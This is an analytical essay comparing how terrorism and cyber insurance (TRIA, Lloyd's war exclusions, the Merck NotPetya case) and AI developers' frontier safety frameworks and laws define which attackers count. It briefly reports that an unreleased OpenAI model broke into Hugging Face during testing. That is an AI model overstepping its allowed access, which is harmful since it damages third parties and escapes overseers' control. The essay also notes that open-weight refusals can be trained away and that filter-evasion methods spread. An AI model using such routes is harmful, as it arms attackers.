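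The current law expires on 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The House bill would also raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029 and require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had begun considering an attack for certification. The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both bills would extend the law by seven years, but they set different thresholds, and as of the next day Congress had not reconciled them (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

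Britain set up a similar backstop, Pool Re, in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. Insurers own it and the British Treasury guarantees its debts. Its members pay premiums into a fund in advance, whereas the American programme collects money only after an attack. The British law defines terrorism as the acts of people working for, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force to overthrow or influence a government. That wording leaves room for dispute over whether the definition covers a lone attacker who belongs to no organisation, even one who causes as much damage as the IRA did.

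### Merck and the meaning of "warlike"

War exclusions are much older than terrorism insurance. Insurers in the Lloyd's market in London added them to shipping policies in the eighteenth century, according to an expert witness in *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company*, which the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court decided in 2023. In an earlier case about the herbicide Agent Orange, the same court explained that insurers exclude war because they base premiums on civilian accidents and deaths, which are no guide to wartime losses.

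The Merck case arose from a cyberattack called NotPetya. Intruders broke into a Ukrainian company that made accounting software and hid malicious code in its updates. Merck, an American drug maker, used the software in Ukraine. On 27 June 2017 the code infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, disrupting manufacturing, research and sales. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal article *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

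Merck had "all risks" property insurance that explicitly covered damage to data and software, with limits totalling $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. But most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultants had concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for Russia. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

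On 1 May 2023 the Appellate Division ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a civilian accounting company outside any armed conflict did not qualify. This applied whether the attacker was "a private actor" or a government, so the court did not have to decide the disputed question of whether Russia was responsible. Eight insurers, with about $699 million at stake, appealed to the state's Supreme Court. The parties settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms were reportedly confidential, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the exclusion.

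In some earlier cases, insurers lost because of who the attackers were. In 1974 a federal appeals court made insurers pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers had destroyed, reasoning that only governments, or groups that function as governments, can wage war. In 2019 another appeals court refused to apply a war exclusion to losses from Hamas rockets, because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign power at the time. An insurer relying on traditional wording may therefore have to show both that the attacker resembled a state and that the attack resembled a military operation. A spy agency's cyberattack on private companies can easily fail the second test, even if everyone agrees who did it.

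The trial judge in Merck's case faulted the insurers for keeping their old wording long after they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. By then the industry had begun to replace that wording. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, dated its first model exclusions for state cyberattacks 25 November 2021, less than two weeks before the ruling.

### What Lloyd's requires for state cyberattacks

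In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers that, starting on 31 March 2023, all standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from state-backed attacks. Turk (2024), the market's chief underwriting officer, explains in the bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings* that a state may attack to disrupt another state, so its attacks may be designed to cause failures across a whole economy. Turk acknowledges that not all state attacks do this and that other events can cause failures on the same scale. Lloyd's is therefore using the attacker's identity as a rough indicator of correlated losses.

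The requirement is narrower than a ban on insuring state attacks. Turk's bulletin sorts exclusions by how much cover they remove and sets out which ones insurers may still use.

| What the policy excludes | Lloyd's rule for new policies since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every state-backed cyberattack, in war or peace | Allowed |
| State-backed attacks in war, plus peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state | Allowed |
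| State-backed attacks in war, plus losses inside a state that a peacetime attack significantly impairs | Allowed |
| State-backed attacks in war, plus peacetime attacks that do broad damage to infrastructure and that a state answers with force | Allowed |
| Losses inside the warring states from attacks in war, plus losses inside a state that a peacetime attack significantly impairs | Banned, although insurers may sell wartime cover as a separate, explicit product |
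| Nothing, or too little to meet the 2022 requirement | Banned |

Most of the permitted exclusions depend on a severity test. In the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a model clause from January 2023, the test is whether the attack had a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the disruption of an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clause gives no monetary figure or number of days without power, so an insurer and its customer could disagree about whether a two-day banking failure was enough. Except in wartime, the clause preserves cover for computers located outside the impaired state.

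Suppose Merck had held a cyber policy with this clause in 2017. If NotPetya was a state operation that seriously impaired Ukraine, the exclusion would have applied to Merck's computers there but not to those in New Jersey. If the insurers could also have shown that the operation was part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine that began in 2014, they could have refused the whole claim. The new wording removes the argument about the word "hostile", but it makes the payout depend on who carried out the attack, which the New Jersey court did not have to decide.

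The rules for deciding whether a state was responsible for a cyberattack have changed. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, in its 2021 version, gave most weight to the view of the government of the country where the affected computers were. Until that government attributed the attack, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference and pay nothing. If the government took too long, could not decide or stayed silent, the insurer had to prove state responsibility with other evidence. The law firm Bradley pointed out in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association* (2022) that the government might itself be the attacker.

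The 2023 version gives no government the leading role in attribution. The insurer and the customer consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include an official statement, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*, a review by another law firm, Jenner & Block, reports that the association also publishes versions with no attribution rules. Some companies have written their own rules, including the reinsurer Munich Re in its *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023). Under that exclusion, an insurer may rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible if the impaired state has not named anyone, but must prove its case if that state takes too long or cannot decide.

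If the evidence in a court dispute is inconclusive, the insurer should have to pay, because it bears the burden of proof. An unidentified attacker is therefore better for the customer than a proven state attacker. If a foreign agency destroys a hospital's records, the hospital might hope that its own government does not blame that agency publicly. The government may also want to stay silent to protect an intelligence source or avoid a diplomatic crisis. The American exemption for enemy attacks on reactors also depends on knowing who sent the attackers.

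### Exclusions for generative AI

Insurers have started to define coverage partly by whether a loss involves AI. In the past, they often covered AI losses under policies that didn't mention AI, for example when a cyber policy paid for a data breach that involved an AI system. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are increasingly addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

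The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business is legally responsible for harm to other people or their property. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A narrower form, ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence (Coverage B Only)* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, generative AI here means a machine-based system trained on data that can create content such as text,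 images or computer code.

Insurers appear keen to use these forms. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, has seen a growing number ask state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, a 2026 article in the Australian trade press, reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. Neither report shows how many businesses have lost cover, and an insurer can get permission to use an optional form but add it to few policies.

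ISO's AI forms do not distinguish between attackers or set a minimum loss. The broadest one could apply to a shop whose chatbot insults a customer and to a company whose model helps a terrorist build a weapon. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that ISO announced an updated war exclusion in the same package of forms, so it is handling war and AI as separate problems. The AI forms show that insurers want to limit an unfamiliar risk, but they offer little evidence about which attackers those insurers fear.

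Under an exclusion based on technology, insurers don't have to determine who attacked, but they do have to determine whether the technology caused the harm. If a poisoner got a few answers from a chatbot and the rest of the information from a library, lawyers could dispute whether the injuries arose out of generative AI.

### Limits by identity and limits by size

A limit based on the attacker's identity is only as reliable as attribution. Years after NotPetya, the parties were still disputing who was responsible, despite having expert consultants and extensive access to each other's evidence. An AI developer has to decide much earlier whether to answer a request, often knowing little more about the customer than an email address and a payment card. A rule that excluded state programmes but covered independent terrorists would be very hard to apply at that point.

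A limit based on the size of the loss avoids this problem. The Treasury can apply TRIA's $100 billion cap by adding up claims, without knowing who attacked. But an insurer that relied only on such a limit would have to pay for war losses until they reached the limit, and a war could bring thousands of customers to their limits at once. This is why TRIA and most of the clauses that Lloyd's allows test both how severe the attack was and who carried it out or why.

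Insurers can measure losses after an attack, but an AI developer would have to predict them. For some requests, predicting the losses is easier than identifying the customer. A question about making a virus more contagious concerns a weapon that could kill millions, whether a student or an intelligence officer asks it. The exclusions for biological and nuclear damage in commercial policies similarly depend on what caused the damage, so an insurer can apply them even if nobody ever finds the attacker.

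## Which actors AI companies and laws name today

Most leading AI developers describe an attacker in their frontier safety frameworks, whereas insurers can exclude biological and nuclear damage without describing one. A framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when a model has them. Each ability has a capability threshold, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards before release, or may not be released at all.

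Frameworks became common after a May 2024 summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. They were voluntary at first, and Zhang notes that it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits them with shaping later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Twelve company policies

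Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the twelve frameworks that developers had published by 21 April 2026. The survey covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The actors named range from near-beginners to governments. Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in its section on CBRN weapons, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory experience of biology. Meta considers "a group with extensive resources", and Google DeepMind mentions "well-resourced state actors" when discussing cyberattacks.

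Magic, a small American company that builds coding models, gives the most specific description of an attacker. This is a malicious person with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Few undergraduates have $1 million, so the description may fit very few people. But because it specifies skill, time and money, a tester could design a trial around it.

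Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of threat. Zhang also found that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have disclosed little about the attackers they expect. Both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall, so they have the most reason to decide before release which attackers to expect.

The table below lists the attackers that six large developers describe. Anthropic's row comes from its July 2026 policy, and the other rows come from the versions in Zhang's survey.

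| Company and version | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree; well-resourced teams without a world-leading specialist | None described |
| OpenAI, v2 (April 2025) | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
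| Google DeepMind, v3.0 (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, v2.0 (April 2026) | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | None described, but the threshold refers to work that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | People with a science or engineering education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
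| Amazon (February 2025) | Non-experts | People with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks |

Most of these descriptions concern skill. They mention money only in vague terms such as "well-resourced", and no entry specifies access to a laboratory, although Meta promises to consider restricted materials and laboratory facilities when it models attackers. Zhang's hypothetical microbiologist, who has a university laboratory and less than $1,000, is therefore hard to classify under most of these policies.

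The vagueness affects test results. OpenAI, for example, wants its testers to approximate the most a real attacker could get out of a model, which depends on how many times the attacker can try. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has about a 10% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance. Zhang points out that most policies give evaluators no basis for choosing between five attempts and 100. The choice also depends on whether the attacker could tell a successful answer from the failed ones.

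### Agreement on non-experts in biology

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum described developers as converging on biological thresholds based on how much a model helps non-experts. A company using such a threshold asks whether its model would let people without specialist training create a known biological threat that they otherwise could not.

According to Zhang's survey, Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all describe people with limited expertise. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it describes its attackers by their resources.

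Starting with non-experts makes practical sense because they vastly outnumber virologists and have the most to gain from information that a trained biologist already knows. They are also easier to study, since a researcher can recruit students for a trial but not a foreign weapons team.

The companies agree only loosely, because "non-expert" covers very different people. A physics graduate has the "undergraduate STEM degree" that Anthropic gives as an example, but may lack the *relevant* technical background that OpenAI requires. A chemistry professor could count as Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" on viruses. Two companies could test the same model on these groups and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

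Companies also differ on what they compare the model with. OpenAI's "High" threshold (reproduced in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*) uses the tools of 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that had only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year stops a company from arguing that its model adds no risk because a competitor's model is already as dangerous. But the result may overstate how much difference withholding the model would make today.

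The companies also consider stronger attackers. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all describe experts as well as non-experts, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for well-resourced teams. The companies have converged on when strong safeguards should begin, which leaves open which attackers those safeguards should eventually be able to stop.

### How Anthropic changed its upper threshold

In Anthropic's policy, the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers people with basic technical backgrounds. A higher threshold covers more capable attackers, and Anthropic has worded it in at least three ways since March 2025.

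The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records most of this history. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially increase the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. In February 2026, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold.

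Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Zhang surveyed version 3.1, from April 2026, in which this threshold refers to "threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, and no longer mentions state programmes. The changelog lists no change to the threshold between the two versions, so the new wording probably dates from version 3.0. The thresholds also no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons, only chemical and biological ones.

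Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.3, from May 2026, and kept that wording in version 3.4. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. To apply this, Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team that would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model has crossed the threshold if the team could use it instead of a specialist and complete every stage of the work, from design to release.

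According to the footnotes, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes, and the weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

The first version of Anthropic's threshold depended partly on who the attacker was. The current version depends on what the attacker has and lacks, so Anthropic can apply it without knowing who the attacker is. For example, a religious cult, a company and a government ministry could all have millions of dollars and some recent graduates.

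The change also leaves out some attackers. A large state programme may already employ several of the world's leading specialists, in which case a model could not give it expertise it lacked but might let those specialists work twice as fast. Under version 2.1, Anthropic would have asked whether this speedup was a substantial improvement, at least for a moderately resourced programme. Under version 3.4, the speedup alone doesn't meet the definition.

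Anthropic could also correctly report that a model had crossed neither threshold even if the model greatly helped someone like Zhang's microbiologist, who has a doctorate and no money. The model would not cross the lower threshold if people with basic backgrounds, such as science undergraduates, could not use it effectively, and it might not cross the upper one if it could not replace a world-leading specialist.

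### Insiders and users backed by states

Who could benefit from a model is a separate question from who must be kept from stealing it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards Anthropic associates with its lower weapons threshold, including filters on dangerous requests and protection for model weights.

Version 2.1 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic gave two reasons related to weapons. It was mainly worried about many people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a widely shared method of evading the filters than through theft. It also judged that few employees could steal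 the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

Google DeepMind makes a similar argument. It expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most help with CBRN weapons, and thinks they are unlikely to steal weights as effectively as the criminal syndicates and insiders in RAND's OC3 category. If the people who gain most from a model can't steal it, the developer can justify weaker protection against theft.

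Both arguments depend on what a thief does with the weights. A foreign agency seeking a commercial advantage would probably keep them secret. An angry employee might publish them, which would give many people an unguarded model, the result Anthropic wanted to prevent. If a threat model excludes a strong thief because only weak attackers benefit from the stolen model, it should include some reason to think the thief won't pass it on.

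Version 3.4 includes much stronger attackers under a different threshold, which concerns AI systems that automate research. Anthropic crosses this threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, or if AI progress becomes about twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic fears that very rapid progress in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself could threaten international security or disrupt the balance of power.

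For models at this level, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover ordinary use of the product, theft of the weights, and malicious employees with the highest level of access. Anthropic also wants controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. Covering insiders is a large change from the insider exclusion in version 2.2, though the recommendation applies to more capable systems.

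The recommended security is weaker than the phrase "top-tier states" suggests. Anthropic thinks it would be roughly RAND's SL4, which does not cover the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A model that could transform weapons research might well attract such an operation. Anthropic says the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies bound by the same credible regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

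These are also recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The same table lists Anthropic's own plans separately. For automated research, they include ambitious security projects, close monitoring of internal AI development and better testing of its safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. Anthropic has promised only to work towards stopping state-backed users.

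*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic therefore now considers itself at the stage where it recommends defending against users backed by top-tier states, although it doesn't attribute reaching that stage to any released model.

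According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of testing its chemical and biological weapons filters better than outside researchers could. It hoped this would eventually help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams trying to bypass its safeguards. In October it announced that it had met the goal with an automated system, whose results it compared with those of programmes that paid outsiders to find weaknesses. Those outsiders are a useful benchmark, but outperforming them doesn't establish that a government team would fail to bypass the filters.

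### OpenAI's framework is still from April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The biological thresholds mention novices at the High level and experts at the Critical level. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends much more on what the model can do without human help.

OpenAI first applied that threshold on 1 September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* says that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This definition leaves little need to specify an attacker's skill. If the model can do the expert work alone, it matters more who can use it and what they want.

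Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had found that Astra might be at the Critical level, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Both events gave OpenAI new information about its models' abilities and behaviour, but not about which people might misuse them.

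OpenAI appears not to have replaced its April 2025 framework by mid-November 2026. On 1 September it still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. On 5 November it gave the Critical rating to another model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models. The April 2025 thresholds therefore seem to remain in force, although OpenAI has added safeguards that the framework did not require.

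OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber even though it crossed the highest threshold, but only to a small group of customers it had vetted for authorised security work, such as finding flaws before criminals do. This safeguard depends on OpenAI choosing trustworthy customers and on those customers protecting their accounts.

### What the laws count as catastrophic

Legislators have mostly defined the harm and left companies to describe the attackers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the state later amended it to follow California's approach. In the European Union, developers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

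| Standard | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum figure |
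| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

COVID-19, Anthropic's benchmark for novel weapons, killed at least seven million people. Counting only deaths, that is about 140,000 times California's threshold of 50. A small group that released a toxic chemical in a crowded station might kill or injure more than 50 people, but could not plausibly cause as much harm as a pandemic. Although Anthropic's upper threshold mentions chemical weapons, the comparison to COVID-19 makes it mainly a test for biological ones.

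Companies handle the difference by keeping separate documents for their own policies and for safety laws. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a separate compliance framework addresses SB 53's lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to the safety laws of different jurisdictions, is also separate from its Preparedness Framework. One of a company's documents can therefore cover an attacker who is too weak to fall under another.

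SB 53 limits the kinds of event that count as catastrophic risks, but does not limit them to events involving novices, terrorists or states. The model must give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. "Expert-level" describes the model's help, so the recipient could be a student or a state scientist.

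Under the condition about oversight, a cyberattack can count if an AI agent shuts down a power grid by itself, but may not if a skilled hacker directs the same model at every step, even though the damage is the same and the human intent is clearer. The condition seems designed more for autonomous systems than for criminals who use AI to improve their attacks.

SB 53 also excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles uplift, but it doesn't account for the user. A textbook may be publicly available but useless to a novice until a model explains it. Lawyers could disagree over whether that explanation is "substantially similar" to the textbook.

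Another exclusion from the definition covers lawful activity by the federal government. This is one of the few cases where a law or policy leaves out an actor based on legal permission instead of capability. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or foreign governments, so it does not exclude state weapons programmes in general. The AI Act has a broader exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever organisation uses them.

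The EU Code covers dangerous help to both weak and strong attackers. Developers must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to CBRN attacks, which mostly concerns people who could not have carried one out before. They must also consider whether it significantly increases the impact an attacker can achieve, and that attacker could be a well-funded group or a state. A developer that tested only for help to novices would miss part of that risk.

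The three standards are less demanding about theft. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum for how capable an attacker those protections must stop. Under the EU Code, developers choose a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, so it covers a state agency only if the developer expects one to attack.

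In effect, the developer writes its own design basis threat. It probably knows its models and security better than any regulator, but it also pays for the defences.

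## The case for covering only attackers with ordinary resources

A developer that writes its own design basis threat could choose a fairly weak attacker. On the narrowest view, the developer should cover only the harm that one person or a small group could cause with consumer tools and materials they can buy, and governments should handle stronger attackers. The developer would test whether its model helps such people and add safeguards if it does. It would not have to test what the model could do for a state weapons laboratory, or protect its weights from a foreign intelligence agency.

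RAND's OC2 grade gives some idea of what "ordinary resources" could mean for cyberattacks. Zhang describes an OC2 attacker as one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Policies on biology are vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces an earlier Anthropic threshold that assumed an attacker with no specialist training but with up to a year and some funding. Anthropic did not say how much funding, so this "non-expert" could have had far more money than an ordinary person.

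Amazon's framework comes close to the narrow scope on attackers' skill, and Google DeepMind's comes close on their resources in its discussion of CBRN weapons. But many arguments for the narrow scope come from people who defend only part of it, such as researchers who exclude states but not well-funded terrorists.

### A scope limited to terrorists

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October 2026, is a good example. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what would have caused it. Casper and colleagues ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists.

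In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines a major event as a terrorism incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. These figures come from laws on frontier AI.

Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers can make a closed model very secure, though not perfectly so, by combining refusal training, filters and account monitoring. With an open-weight model, a user can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most, or download a copy that someone else has already altered.

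The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. In the interview, Casper suggests that credible risks are at most a year or two away and may already exist. Open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he thinks one might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident to learn from.

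The pre-mortem's scope limits the type of perpetrator and the size of the harm, but not the attacker's resources. It would include a terrorist organisation with $10 million and its own laboratory, as well as Zhang's microbiologist with access to a university laboratory. A scope limited to attackers with ordinary resources excludes both. The pre-mortem therefore supports paying special attention to terrorists, but not ignoring those who are rich or well equipped.

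GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report by Isabella Duan and colleagues, also focuses on non-state actors. It covers five practices: filtering the training data, adjusting the model after its initial training, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing it before release. Several of these affect everyone, so they may also hinder people outside the report's scope. For example, if a developer removes a dangerous fact from the training data, neither a terrorist nor a government scientist can get it from the model.

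### There are far more weak attackers

The most common argument for concentrating on weak attackers is that there are many of them. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, predicts that AI, together with better robots, sensors and energy production, will let ever-smaller groups use violence effectively and from a distance. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay collection by American and Chinese researchers, points out that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks small, non-expert groups may now have abilities that once belonged only to armed forces and large states. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would bring down civilisation whatever happened to themselves, matters much more if millions of people have the means to do it.

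Most terrorists don't seem to want exotic weapons. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, says they have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. It adds that many of the AI threats people fear remain hypothetical. Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) summarises a CSIS study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which found that guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Experimenting takes time and money, and gives the police more chances to notice or infiltrate a group. In their study, Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

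AI could weaken this preference by making experiments cheaper and safer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, who described using leading AI models to make bombs deadlier, plan tactics and study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." None of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that AI will make familiar attacks more effective before it leads terrorists to engineer viruses.

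Anyone who relies on the numbers argument should therefore also consider bombings and vehicle attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as CBRN ones. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) adds that tests about pandemic viruses are a poor guide to explosives or chemical weapons, because making those involves different technical steps. A bomb in a crowd could easily exceed California's casualty threshold. A developer that used the numbers argument to exclude some attackers would therefore have to add conventional attacks to its threat models.

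### States have more to lose

Governments have territory, an economy and leaders who usually want to stay alive, so other governments can deter them by threatening to retaliate. That threat does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. States also have reasons to cooperate against terrorists. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on what their models should refuse to answer, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up an emergency channel.

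Deterrence works only if the attacker expects the victim to find out who was responsible. Chan wants the emergency channel partly because a terrorist group might make its attack look like the work of another country. A government could also pass its own attack off as terrorism. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear weapons easier to monitor. Governments banned biological weapons half a century ago but have never agreed on how to verify compliance. A state might therefore hope to hide both the weapon and its own role in an attack.

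Such a state would still be taking an enormous risk, because a contagious disease could spread to its own population and investigators might trace the outbreak years later. The argument from deterrence is much less convincing for cyberattacks. If Russia was behind NotPetya, as the insurers' consultants believed, the threat of retaliation failed to prevent an attack that cost Merck alone more than the damage threshold in the Belfer definition.

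### States can get help elsewhere

The counterfactual argument compares what a state could do with and without a particular company's model. A large state already employs weapons specialists and can train or obtain an AI model of its own, so one developer's refusal to help may change little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing the leading closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a major military power could afford. Consistent with this argument, Google DeepMind expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most help with CBRN weapons.

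Most governments are not major military powers, though, and money may not be enough. Chan notes that American and Chinese companies develop and run the vast majority of the best models, and that those two countries also have the most powerful computing clusters. Other governments would probably need somebody else's model. They could try to steal one, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Downloading an open-weight model would be much easier. Zhang cites an estimate that these trail closed models by six months to a year, so a developer that turned away a foreign weapons programme might delay it by that much.

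Terrorists can download the same open-weight models as states. If those models make it pointless to refuse a state, they should also make it pointless to refuse a novice, and even the narrow scope would be too wide. Defenders of that scope could answer that having to use a weaker model sets a novice back more. Experienced virologists can spot the model's mistakes and work around them, while a beginner may not notice them until the work fails. This is plausible, but the difference will shrink as open-weight models become more reliable.

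The counterfactual argument also assumes that specialists gain little from AI. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 did not establish that.

### Safeguards against unskilled users

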